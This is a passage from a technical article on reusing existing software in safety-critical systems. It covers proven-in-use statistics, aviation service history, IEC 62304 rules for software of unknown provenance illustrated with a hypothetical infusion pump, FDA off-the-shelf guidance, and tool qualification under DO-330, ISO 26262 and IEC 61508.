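| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ | 95% | 3 × 10⁹ |

Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* uses a chi-squared table to get the 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷, which matches the formula's result. Most of the difference between the two standards comes from their confidence levels. A program whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing ISO's test and a 5% chance of passing the IEC's.

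The IEC's figures are also stricter than they need to be, because they are based on the lower end of each SIL's failure-rate range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the upper end. It describes a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours. This is more than three times what the paper's table requires at 95% confidence, but only a third of what Annex D requires. The choice of end changes the required hours by a factor of ten, so an assessor should ask which one a supplier has used.

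For functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers count demands instead of hours. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per demand at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. A team that can simulate one realistic demand every ten minutes needs 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous testing. Littlewood and Wright, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, study this kind of testing, in which the test cases have the same statistical properties as real use. At modest targets, testing for the new use is often a better choice than relying on old records.

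### An unchanged candidate in cars

Clause 14 of ISO 26262's Part 8 calls the component a "candidate". Heininger's *ISO 26262* (2014) summarises the rules. The candidate's definition and conditions of use must be identical to those of a product already in operation, or have a very high degree of commonality with them. The manufacturer must have kept the candidate under configuration and change management during its service period and afterwards. It must justify how it calculated the service period and record every observed incident in which the candidate might have affected safety. A proven-in-use argument can cover random and systematic failures, but not failures from ageing.

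Heininger works through seven cases of software reuse and applies the proven-in-use argument to only one, a widely used commercial product that may not have been meant for cars. Unmodified software that already meets ISO 26262 at the required ASIL does not need the argument. The argument is not available in his cases where such software moves to a higher ASIL or the integrator modifies it.

The required operating hours are easier to reach in cars than in most industries. If a car runs for 400 hours a year, three million cars accumulate 1.2 × 10⁹ hours in one year, which is the figure for ASIL D. Large manufacturers sell that many cars with the same part, but they seldom keep the software unchanged for long. A component that moves from family cars to delivery vans may also operate under different conditions.

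### Matching inputs in industry

The IEC's 2016 technical specification for route 2S of IEC 61508 applies only up to SIL 2 and sets detailed rules for how closely the new use must resemble the old one. The integrator must document every combination of input data that the claim covers and that will occur in the new use, along with the sequences and timing of the reused functions. The input combinations must have occurred with the same relative frequency in the old use. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical in both uses.

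The documentation is extensive because even a function with two 16-bit inputs has about 4.3 billion combinations of values, not counting sequence or timing. The specification suggests partitioning the input data mathematically so that an engineer can treat many similar values as one group, but warns that this may be difficult to justify for analogue inputs and clock signals. Even perfectly matching inputs don't guarantee the same result, because hidden states inside the software can affect its behaviour.

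Operating records alone are not enough. The integrator must also analyse whether the software and its hardware suit the new application, test them together, and estimate how much confidence each test provides.

The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, has a related argument called prior use. The company that runs the plant typically makes this argument from its own experience, and for a whole device, such as a pressure transmitter with its built-in software. The company considers the manufacturer's quality system and how the device has performed in similar conditions, but does not have to show a fixed number of failure-free hours. Plant staff see failures that the manufacturer may never hear about, but one company usually has far fewer units than the manufacturer has sold, so prior use is weaker as a statistical argument.

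### Aviation without a minimum

DO-178C accepts service history as an alternative way to meet some of its objectives. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a study for the FAA, examined the corresponding rules in DO-178B. DO-178B defines product service history as an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment and its successive failures are recorded. The period has to be unbroken so that an applicant cannot leave out months with many failures.

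The authority looks at how well the supplier controlled versions and collected problem reports, how stable the software has become, whether the old environment is relevant to the new one, how often errors occurred, and the possible effects of later modifications. It has no fixed number of service hours to require. The committee behind DO-178B looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification and concluded that none gave enough confidence. A later committee discussed minimum service periods for each software level but could not agree on any.

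Even a long service history covers only part of what DO-178B requires. At the highest level the standard had 66 objectives, and Ferrell and Ferrell estimated that about 60% of them concerned verification. Operation resembles a long and varied test, so it can help meet the verification objectives, but it provides little evidence about planning, development or quality assurance. Two groups drew up tables showing which objectives service history could replace, but neither group's tables were widely accepted. An applicant therefore has to fill the gaps from whatever development records survive, or protect the rest of the system with partitions and monitors.

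Fourteen years later, the FAA sponsored a second study, *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016). Authorities and applicants were still agreeing on criteria case by case. The study turned existing guidance into flow charts of detailed questions and found that most paths through them ended with the applicant discarding the service history. The researchers believed that certification projects were then considering service experience only for level D hardware, and not for software.

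Mutuel and colleagues also proposed a simpler method with minimum periods: more than a million flight hours at level A, 10,000 at level B, 100 at level C and a single hour at level D. The applicant would also have to describe how the component works, in more detail at higher levels. The minimum comes from

t = c / P

where P is the permitted rate of the failure condition and c is the component's contribution to it. For a catastrophic condition P is 10⁻⁹, so a million hours corresponds to c = 0.001. The other levels imply the same value. The periods therefore suit a component whose failure leads to the dangerous condition about one time in a thousand, and they are far too short for one whose failure always does.

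The method also allows one failure within the period. A program whose true failure rate is 1/t would have at most one failure in t hours 74% of the time, so passing the test gives only 26% confidence that the rate is lower. The calculation assumes, for lack of better statistics, that design faults cause failures as often as random faults do. The study was research, not FAA policy, and Mutuel and colleagues acknowledged that certification projects did not yet use the method.

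### The limits of observation

Ladkin and Littlewood call two 1993 papers "canonical" on using operating history to predict reliability. In the first, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that measuring the reliability of software whose failure could kill is infeasible, because the required failure rates are far lower than testing can confirm. The figure of 342 years illustrates this problem.

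Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid such long testing. Reliability growth models use the pattern of past failures to predict how a program will improve as its developers remove faults. But a program in the 10⁻⁹ class fails so rarely that collecting the pattern takes about as long as testing the program directly. The second way is to have separate teams write several versions and use the majority output. If two versions each fail independently at a rate of 10⁻⁵, joint failures should be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argued that somebody must first show that the versions fail independently, and that testing for such rare joint failures also takes an infeasible amount of time. In experiments, separately written versions had sometimes failed on the same inputs.

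Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half. Judging by its record alone, a program that has run for ten years without failing has even odds of running for another ten. Even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours require about 10⁹ hours of earlier failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and doubted that any of it could close so large a gap.

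Operating data is still useful, but these arguments limit the claims it can support alone, and the limit depends on the number of units. The 1.6 billion hours of data that the American nuclear industry collected would support a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence, but only if all the hours came from one program with one operational profile and the industry had counted every failure.

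### Adding confidence from development

An observer of well-made software has an opinion about it before it runs. Conservative Bayesian inference includes that opinion in the calculation without requiring the observer to specify much. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work of this kind by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, who combined operating history with evidence that a program may be free of faults.

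Suppose that, after reviewing the design, proofs and tests, an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. The program then runs for 10 million hours without a dangerous failure. How likely is one when a new fleet runs the program for another million hours under the same operational profile?

If the program is fault-free, the answer is zero. If it does have a fault, nobody knows how often the fault will cause trouble, so the assessor assumes the rate that gives the worst forecast. A high rate is implausible, since the program would probably have failed already. A very low rate hardly matters over a million hours. The worst value lies in between, and here it is about 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, the program had a 37% chance of surviving the first 10 million hours and has a 9.5% chance of failing in the next million. Bayes' rule gives

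(0.1 × 0.37 × 0.095) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.004

The chance of failure is therefore at most about 0.4%. With no prior opinion, the operating record gives 1/11, or about 9%, and the assessor's prior confidence alone allows up to 10%. Combining the two gives a much lower figure than either alone because each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open.

Averaged over the million hours, 0.4% is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Under the formula for failure-free time, showing such a rate at 95% confidence would take about 750 million hours, and this program has run for only 10 million. The result answers the 1993 papers because it reaches nearly the same range of failure rates with a feasible amount of data.

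The bound depends heavily on the 90% prior confidence, however. At 50%, it rises to about 2.6%. Assessors have no agreed way to turn a development record into such a number, and Ladkin's complaint about missing evidence for recommended methods applies here too. An assessor who is unsure could report results for several priors, which would at least show readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

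Prior confidence that a program has no dangerous faults can carry over to a new system, because such a program stays free of them in every environment that its requirements fit. The failure-free hours, however, apply only to the old profile. If the new profile has nothing in common with it, the bound in this example may return to 10%.

### When a rare input becomes common

The dependence on profile is easiest to see if the inputs are divided into classes. Let fᵢ be the number of times per hour that class i occurs, and pᵢ the chance that the program fails when it does. Then

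λ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

A program's overall probability of failure is a sum over the types of input it receives, with the chance of failure on each type weighted by how often that type occurs. Those chances depend mostly on the program, but the frequencies depend on its environment. A clean operating record is therefore evidence about the overall probability of failure under the input frequencies of the previous environment.

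In an invented example, a pump controller has run in factories with a reliable power supply. An integrator now wants to install it at a remote mine, where the generator cuts out about once every 100 hours.

| Input class | Chance of failure each time | Factory: times per hour | Factory: failures per hour | Mine: times per hour | Mine: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control cycle | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
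| Restart after a power cut | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | | about 10⁻⁵ |

The controller fails about 900 times as often at the mine as in the factories, with the same code. In the factories, the expected number of failures over 30 million hours is only 0.33, so it may well have run that long without one. That record supports a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, which is correct for factories. A hundred controllers at mines like this one would have about nine failures a year.

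The factory record does provide some evidence about the mine. Over 30 million hours the factories had about 300 restarts, all successful, which shows at 95% confidence that a restart fails less than 1% of the time. At the mine, where there is one restart every 100 hours, the strongest claim this supports is a failure rate below about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is a thousand times weaker than the claim for factories. The integrator can make this claim only if somebody counted the restarts, so suppliers who hope to reuse operating history should record how often each class of input occurs, as well as total hours.

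Total operating hours can mislead when most copies of a program run in conditions unlike the proposed ones. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of 10,000 copies in use, only 10 of them in similar conditions. After a year without failures, all the copies together would support a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence, but the 10 relevant copies would support only about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

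Ferrell and Ferrell also describe the American Patriot missile system, whose designers had expected it to defend against aircraft over short periods. During the 1991 Gulf War, soldiers used it against ballistic missiles and kept it running for days. Such long continuous operation had been a rare class of input. An uncorrected drift in the system's clock grew with running time, and at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia it failed to intercept a Scud. They think this mismatch between expected and actual use was harder to foresee than the one on Ariane 5, because it came from redefining the system's whole environment.

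Sometimes nobody has listed the relevant class. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of operating history from places with good reception could have exposed this dependence.

### Missing reports and changing versions

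The formula for failure-free time also assumes that someone notices and reports every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, at random, the rate of reported failures is λ/10, so a supplier who has received no reports needs ten times as many hours to support the same claim.

In practice, reporting isn't random. Ferrell and Ferrell note that users who find a way around a problem may stop reporting it, and that some suppliers do not ask for reports of a fault they already know about. Suppliers may also leave out problems they find in their own laboratories. Some programs cannot detect their own errors, so they continue with wrong results and the user has no reason to complain. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures, with no false alarms. Hardly any commercial product can meet that requirement, although a safety function whose every operation is logged may come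 close.

Software changes can also reduce how much of the service history counts. Suppose a program has 30 million failure-free hours divided equally among six releases. If the changes were large enough that only the latest release counts, 5 million hours remain, and the failure rate they support at 95% confidence rises from 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. DO-178B did not specify when a change should reset the count of hours. Some reliability models reset it after every major change, while others try to adjust for the change.

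The count of hours starts again after every correction because corrections can introduce faults, even though most presumably improve the program. Some users never install them, so the supplier has to know which version produced which hours. Ferrell and Ferrell suggest looking for jumps in the number of problem reports after each release. Repeated jumps are a sign that the supplier does not analyse or test its changes well, which is also evidence about the next release.

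A fault that appears in service ends the failure-free record, and correcting it may require the supplier to start a new one. The supplier therefore has a commercial incentive to classify the failure as irrelevant or the correction as minor. An independent assessor should see the original reports before accepting either classification.

### Is Annex D sound for software?

Annex D recommends its statistical approach especially for operating systems, library modules, compilers and other system software. Michael Pont quoted this recommendation on a mailing list, and Ladkin (2015) replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that the recommendation clearly showed the need to revise the annex.

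Ladkin gives his reasons in the paper with Littlewood. Assessors had told him that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and conclude that their software is good enough for SIL 2, 3 or 4. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that, for an operating system, the mathematics makes sense only if one trial is a whole run, from startup to shutdown. The input to that trial is every signal that arrives during the run, with its timing. Almost certainly no such sequence has ever occurred twice, and past sequences are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones.

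The mathematics requires each run to start afresh, but the trials may not be independent. Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts and uses the contents to help generate random numbers, so something from the previous run carries over into the next.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new input distributions must be identical, not just similar. They imagine a program with a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its safety function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the program will fail, even though the two distributions match everywhere else.

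This rule is stricter than the mathematics requires. If no input becomes more than k times as frequent in the new use, every term in the sum for λ grows by at most a factor of k, so

λ(new) ≤ k × λ(old)

An integrator who can show that k is no more than 2 needs only twice as many failure-free hours. This does not work for the maintenance mode, because its frequency rises from zero, which no finite k allows. An integrator can often find a credible k for a simple function with a few well-understood classes of input, but it is hard to see how to find one for an operating system, so Ladkin and Littlewood's main conclusion still holds.

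Daniels and Tudor reject the approach more broadly, calling it "flawed" to model software execution as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that all have the same chance of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples don't meet the conditions for such a process. His defense of the statistics is consistent with his earlier criticism of the standard's account of them. He and Littlewood regard statistical evaluation as increasingly important, and want engineers to establish that its conditions are met before using it.

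In a mailing-list thread also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, one reader saw little use in the pair's advice. He argued that they could have proposed any distribution, added that it works only for suitable data, and been just as correct. He thought engineers should instead find out which distribution their data have and base the analysis on that. This would be good advice for a program with hundreds of recorded failures, but a proven-in-use claim usually comes with none. The engineer then has no failure data to fit a distribution to and has to justify the model from the way the software operates.

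Annex D works best for a protection function that returns to the same state after each demand. The annex's numbers are sound for such a function if its users can log every demand and its outcome, and know roughly which kinds of demand will occur in future. The numbers are much less reliable for operating systems, for which the annex also recommends them, because hardly anyone can describe an operating system's inputs well enough to compare two uses.

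The IEC has revised Annex D for the third edition, with new wording, explanations and examples. The new Part 3 will also extend the 2016 specification's requirements to SC 3 and SC 4, which require far more failure-free hours. If Part 3 keeps the requirement that inputs recur with the same relative frequency, the extension will mostly help suppliers of small, stable functions. Suppliers of operating systems will probably still need development evidence, even if they have billions of hours of use.

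## Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

Most of IEC 62304's requirements for components made by others concern what could happen to the patient if the component fails. The standard requires little evidence about how the component was made, so a medical device maker who wants to build on Linux can largely avoid arguing about operating hours.

The standard calls these components SOUP, for software of unknown provenance. *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers* (Chen, 2026) quotes the full definition, which covers both generally available software that was not developed for use in the medical device and previously developed software without adequate development records. A company's own program can therefore be SOUP if its records are missing.

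SOUP can be excellent software. Chen counts the Linux kernel and the encryption library OpenSSL among the most thoroughly tested components in existence, but a device maker can't produce their full development records. Sometimes a supplier can provide such records, and the software then no longer counts as SOUP. BlackBerry's QNX OS for Safety, for example, is certified to the strictest class of IEC 62304.

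According to Chen, a set of answers by Choudhuri, Cobbaert and colleagues (2015) about the European version of the standard allows a manufacturer to label all its software SOUP and skip the development requirements if the software fits the definition, but doing so may not save any work.

### Assuming that the software fails

To choose a safety class, the manufacturer assumes that the software fails and works out what harm could follow. The chance of harm from a software failure is

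P(harm) = P(software fails) × P(danger reaches someone, given the failure) × P(harm, given the danger)

and the manufacturer sets the first factor to 1. Nobody then has to estimate a failure rate for the software. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, warns that manufacturers tend to overlook the explanation attached to this rule, which limits it to choosing the class.

The manufacturer can count protections outside the software when it assesses the harm. The software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the external protections make the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it is class B if the worst remaining harm is non-serious injury, and class C if it is serious injury or death. Under the 2006 edition, only hardware protections counted. Since a 2015 amendment, an independent software system or a clinical procedure can also count.

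Each SOUP item inherits the safety class of the whole software system that contains it. In Chen's example, a logging library inside a class C dose calculator is also class C. The manufacturer can give the library a lower class only by segregating it so that its failure cannot spread, for instance with memory protection or a separate processor. Chen expects auditors to reject a claim of "logical separation" at class C if no test data supports it.

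### The duties, applied to an infusion pump

A hypothetical pump delivers a painkiller at 2 mL per hour. Its flow sensor is noisy, so an open-source library averages the last 20 readings, which arrive ten times a second. The control program speeds up the motor when the average is too low and slows it when the average is too high. The table lists the standard's main duties for a SOUP item and what the pump's manufacturer might record.

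| Duty | Clause | Classes | Entry for the filtering library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the item by title, manufacturer and version | 8.1.2 | A, B, C | Library name, its volunteer maintainers, version 2.4.1 |
| Plan how to handle upgrades, fixes, patches and obsolescence | 6.1 | A, B, C | Read the maintainers' release notes every month |
| State functional and performance requirements | 5.3.3 | B, C | Average of the last 20 readings, accurate to 2%, within 5 ms |
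| State the hardware and software that the item needs | 5.3.4 | B, C | 32-bit processor, 16 kB of free memory, a named maths library |
| Identify the segregation needed to control risk | 5.3.5 | C | Not required while the pump is class B |
| Consider the item's failure as a cause of danger | 7.1.2 | B, C | Average too low: overdose. Average too high: too little painkiller |
| Evaluate the supplier's published anomaly lists | 7.1.3 | B, C | 40 open reports for version 2.4.1, two of them relevant |
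| Analyse changes for their effect on safety | 7.4 | A, B, C (effect on existing protections: B, C) | Repeat the analysis before moving to version 2.5 |

The requirements in the third row describe what this pump needs, which may be a small part of what the library can do. OpenRegulatory, which publishes templates for device makers, suggests writing them as an answer to a colleague who asks "why did we import this library?" Under clause 5.3.6, the manufacturer of a class B or C system must also verify that the device's design lets the SOUP item work properly.

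Class A carries few of these duties. Chen's summary includes an anomaly review for class A, which is sensible but goes beyond clause 7.1.3.

Suppose that 38 of the 40 open reports concern functions the pump never calls. Another describes a slow memory leak, which is harmless because the pump restarts every day. The last is more serious because, after an invalid reading, the library returns zero until it has received 20 valid ones. For those two seconds, the control program registers zero flow and runs the motor at full speed. The manufacturer can prevent this by discarding invalid readings before they reach the library.

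Reassessment matters even when a new version is better for most users. If version 2.5 averages 200 readings by default, the output becomes smoother but reflects the last 20 seconds instead of the last two. The control program would then react too late and could swing between pumping too much and too little.

### An independent limit on the dose

At full speed the motor delivers 120 mL per hour. If the library kept returning zero, the patient would receive an hour's dose every minute.

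The pump therefore has a separate circuit with its own sensor on the motor shaft and no software. It cuts the power and sounds an alarm if the pump delivers more than 1 mL in any ten minutes. At full speed this takes 30 seconds, by which time the patient has received half an hour's dose. (A circuit that reacted only to sustained high speed would be easier to build, but a fault that ran the motor in short bursts could get past it.)

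The circuit can miss a smaller error. If the library reports a third of the true flow, the control program settles at 6 mL per hour, which is exactly the circuit's limit. The patient then gets three times the prescribed dose until a nurse makes the hourly check. Suppose the manufacturer's medical advisers expect this to cause drowsiness but no serious injury. An average that is too high leaves the patient in pain. The circuit cannot prevent this, but it is not a serious injury either. The software is therefore class B.

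This classification depends on the circuit working when it is needed. If the circuit fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the pump tests it every day, the average chance that it is already broken is

10⁻⁶ × 24 / 2 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 80,000. If nobody tests it over five years of continuous use, the average rises to about 1 in 50. The manufacturer has assumed that the software fails, so nearly all the protection against a large overdose comes from this circuit and its daily test.

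### Removing the limit

Suppose a cheaper model of the pump leaves out the circuit. The library is the same, but if it kept returning zero, the motor could empty a 50 mL syringe in 25 minutes and give the patient about a day's dose. The next hourly check may come too late, so the software is now class C.

Segregation is the only new duty in the table. Most of the extra work is on the manufacturer's own code, which now needs a detailed design for every unit and interface. The extra documentation does not make the library safer, so the manufacturer still has to control the risk of an overdose.

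The manufacturer could add a software check that compares the library's average with the motor speed, and keep that check in protected memory. This may reduce the risk, but it cannot lower the software system's class because the check is part of the same system. The manufacturer could also replace the library. A function that averages 20 numbers takes a few dozen lines, so writing it in-house with full records would probably be easier than justifying the library at class C. Replacement is not an option when the SOUP is an operating system.

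AECL left some of its older machines' interlocks out of the Therac-25. Under IEC 62304, the company would have had to reclassify the software for the new machine.

### Older medical software

Many devices on sale contain software that predates the standard. The 2015 amendment added a route for this "legacy software" in clause 4.4. The route applies to medical device software that was lawfully placed on the market and is still sold, but lacks enough evidence that it was developed to the current standard. A general-purpose library does not qualify by itself because it was never medical device software.

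The manufacturer first reviews incidents and other feedback from use, and assesses the risks of continuing to use the software. It then compares its existing requirements, architecture, system tests and risk files with those required for the software's class. It judges how much filling each gap would reduce risk and creates only the documents that seem worthwhile, with system test records as the minimum. Finally, it records the software's version and the reasons for continuing to use it.

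The amendment's approach is more forgiving than route 3S of IEC 61508. It makes sense for a device that has treated patients for years, since a design document written long afterwards may reveal little about the device's dangers. But the manufacturer decides which gaps matter, and it has an interest in finding few. Later changes to the software must follow the amended standard's normal maintenance process.

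### The FDA's approach to off-the-shelf software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale. Its nonbinding guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), first issued in 1999, describes the evidence the FDA recommends for generally available components whose life cycle the device maker does not fully control.

The FDA's assessment requirements overlap heavily with those for SOUP, although Chen calls them the same. The FDA also requires exact versions, a risk assessment, test results and a current list of defects. But the two schemes treat containment differently. The FDA requires the higher of its two documentation levels, Enhanced, if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. Manufacturers assess this risk before they count any protections. The infusion pump would therefore need Enhanced documentation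 with or without its limiting circuit, while removing the circuit would change its IEC class from B to C.

At the Enhanced level, the FDA also wants assurance that the component's developer used suitable methods, which IEC 62304 does not require for SOUP. For a volunteer project, the device maker might have to review the public code, tests and change history itself. If it cannot give this assurance and the risk remaining after protections is unacceptable, the FDA warns that the component may be unsuitable. Containment can therefore make a component of obscure origin usable, but it does not reduce the documentation level.

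The same kind of component can need different evidence in different devices. The FDA places a phone app that helps assess mild concussion at the Basic level, so the phone's operating system needs only Basic documentation. The FDA places software that screens images for retinal disease at the Enhanced level because a false result could lead to serious injury, so the operating systems it runs on need Enhanced documentation.

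Commercial suppliers can send confidential development records directly to the FDA in a "master file", without having to show them to the device maker. This resembles the escrow arrangement in aviation. The device maker must still test the component in its own device and validate the device with every version of the component that it allows.

The device maker also needs a plan for when the developer changes the component or stops supporting it. The FDA notes that an off-the-shelf component may no longer exist two years later, while a hospital may use the device for much longer.

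According to Chen, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act separately requires makers of connected devices to keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the device's software components, including libraries that other libraries bring in. Guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2023) describes how manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators can use an SBOM. It helps them find affected devices when one vulnerability affects many products. An SBOM cannot replace the SOUP records, because it identifies components without recording what a device needs from them or what happens when they fail.

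### The second edition

The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, still appears to be current in December 2026. Some trade guides announced its replacement too early. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* listed publication as expected from late 2026, and another version of the same guide gave the date as 12 August. In mid-November, however, BSI, the British standards body, still listed the new edition as in development on its project page, *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*.

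In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the drafting group had received nearly 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and planned to issue a second draft within weeks. The institute did not expect a final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029, although the IEC forecast October 2028. A delay would be unsurprising, since the IEC circulated a third draft of an earlier attempt at a second edition for voting in early 2021 but never published it.

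The current project would replace the three classes with two levels of process rigour. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C. The pump's software would then be at Level II with or without the limiting circuit. According to the Johner Institute, a German committee has discussed how manufacturers could keep something like the old classes B and C within Level II.

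IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the IEC's design specification limits Level I, the lower level, to software that a preliminary risk analysis finds cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. Containing the software with an external protection that only makes the risk acceptable might therefore no longer be enough for Level I, though the wording could still change.

According to BSI, the draft has a wider scope, covering "health software" such as hospital record systems and wellness apps as well as medical devices. It includes software with artificial intelligence but leaves out data quality and the validation of behaviour that emerges from training. IntuitionLabs, citing the German engineering association VDE, says the July working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. The draft keeps requirements for SOUP and moves the legacy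 route to an annex.

### Faults that nobody has reported

The required review of anomaly lists covers only faults that somebody has noticed and reported. For example, most users of the pump's filtering library might use it to clean up sound recordings. They would not hear a rounding error that affects only very small, slowly changing values, but the same error could make the pump misread a flow of 2 mL per hour. A short list may also mean that the library has few users, or that its maintainers close reports quickly.

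The classification rule in IEC 62304 addresses unreported faults by requiring the manufacturer to assume that the software will fail. This works well for the pump with the limiting circuit, because the circuit protects the patient from a large overdose whether or not anyone has reported the fault. The safety argument for that pump does not depend on the anomaly list being complete, but checking the list takes little effort and helps find some faults early.

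The answer is much weaker for the pump without the circuit, and for any device where people depend on the SOUP working correctly. An external limit can stop a pump, but it cannot make a diagnostic program find a tumour that its image library has blurred. Such a limit also covers only the effects the manufacturer has analysed. The FDA warns that new off-the-shelf components bring "unknown logic paths and complexities" into a product, and it recommends a full regression test of the system when they are added.

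Tests with the device's own data can reduce this uncertainty. If the pump's maker replays 3,000 independent, realistic sensor dropouts through version 2.4.1 and the control program handles every one correctly, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such dropouts would cause an error. The claim covers unreported faults, but only for dropouts like those tested.

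## Qualifying tools that build or check a system

The pump maker's replay of 3,000 sensor dropouts is reliable only if the program that ran it and compared the results works correctly. That program and the compiler that built the pump's software are both tools. Neither goes into a pump, but a fault in either can leave a dangerous error in the finished product.

Aviation has the most detailed rules for tools, summarised in *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015). An applicant must qualify a tool when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that certification requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The applicant then has to show that the tool provides at least as much confidence as the step it replaces.

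Most compilers do not need to be qualified because developers test the compiled program. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that applicants rarely qualify a compiler because it takes so much effort. Instead, they test the program on the target hardware and check any machine code that they cannot trace to the source.

The rules also depend on the kind of damage a tool can do. A compiler can put an error into a correct program, for instance by removing a limit check that is not actually redundant. A static analyser, which looks for errors in code without running it, can only miss an error that a programmer has already made. The rules for analysers are milder because an analyser's fault does harm only when the programmer has also made a mistake.

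### DO-330's criteria and levels

RTCA published DO-330, its standard for tool qualification, together with DO-178C in 2011. DO-178C has three criteria for deciding how rigorous the qualification must be:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its result to drop or reduce some other step.
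- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the applicant claims credit only for the step that the tool automates.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and other steps are dropped | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
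| 3: could miss an error, with no further credit | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same analyser can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on how the applicant uses it. Suppose it looks for array accesses that run past the end of the array. If it only replaces that part of a code review, criterion 3 applies. If the applicant also cancels some robustness tests because the analyser found nothing, criterion 2 applies, since neither the review nor the cancelled tests can then catch an error that the analyser misses.

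Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the user can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any data from its developer. The user writes down what the tool must do, tests the tool against that list, and checks whether its known problems matter. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and evidence that it meets its own requirements. Cofer compares the objectives for TQL-1 through TQL-4 to those for the safety-critical software itself.

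A user who cannot get the data for TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit. Pothon suggests that operating experience could later justify the higher level, if the other verification steps never find any errors during that time. That argument needs caution at level A. If a review has found no errors in 300 modules, we can be 95% confident only that it would find an error in fewer than about 1 in 100 similar modules.

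Developers also use tools to build and check other tools, which could lead to an endless chain of qualifications. DO-330 limits the work by dropping criterion 2 for tools used this way. A tool that could insert an error into another tool needs the same TQL as that other tool, and one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5.

### Tool classes in cars and industry

ISO 26262 rates a tool's impact separately from the likelihood of catching its errors. The integrator assigns tool impact TI1 if a malfunctioning tool can neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. For a TI2 tool, the integrator then rates confidence that the rest of the process will prevent or detect the tool's errors, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low or unknown). These ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 or TD1 gives TCL1, which needs no qualification, while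 TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. The ASIL does not change the TCL, but it affects which qualification methods the standard recommends. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the standard recommends validating the tool by testing, or developing it to a safety standard, more strongly than relying on past use.

IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they do. The output of a T1 tool contributes nothing to the executable program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification and could miss a defect. A T3 tool produces something that ends up in the executable program, directly or indirectly.

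| Tool and its use | Aviation, level A | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor for requirements that people then review | No qualification | TCL1 | T1 |
| Static analyser that replaces a manual check | TQL-5 under criterion 3 | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later checks | T2 |
| Code generator whose output engineers fully review and test | No qualification | Usually TCL1 | T3 |
| Code generator whose output nobody checks | TQL-1 | TCL3 | T3 |

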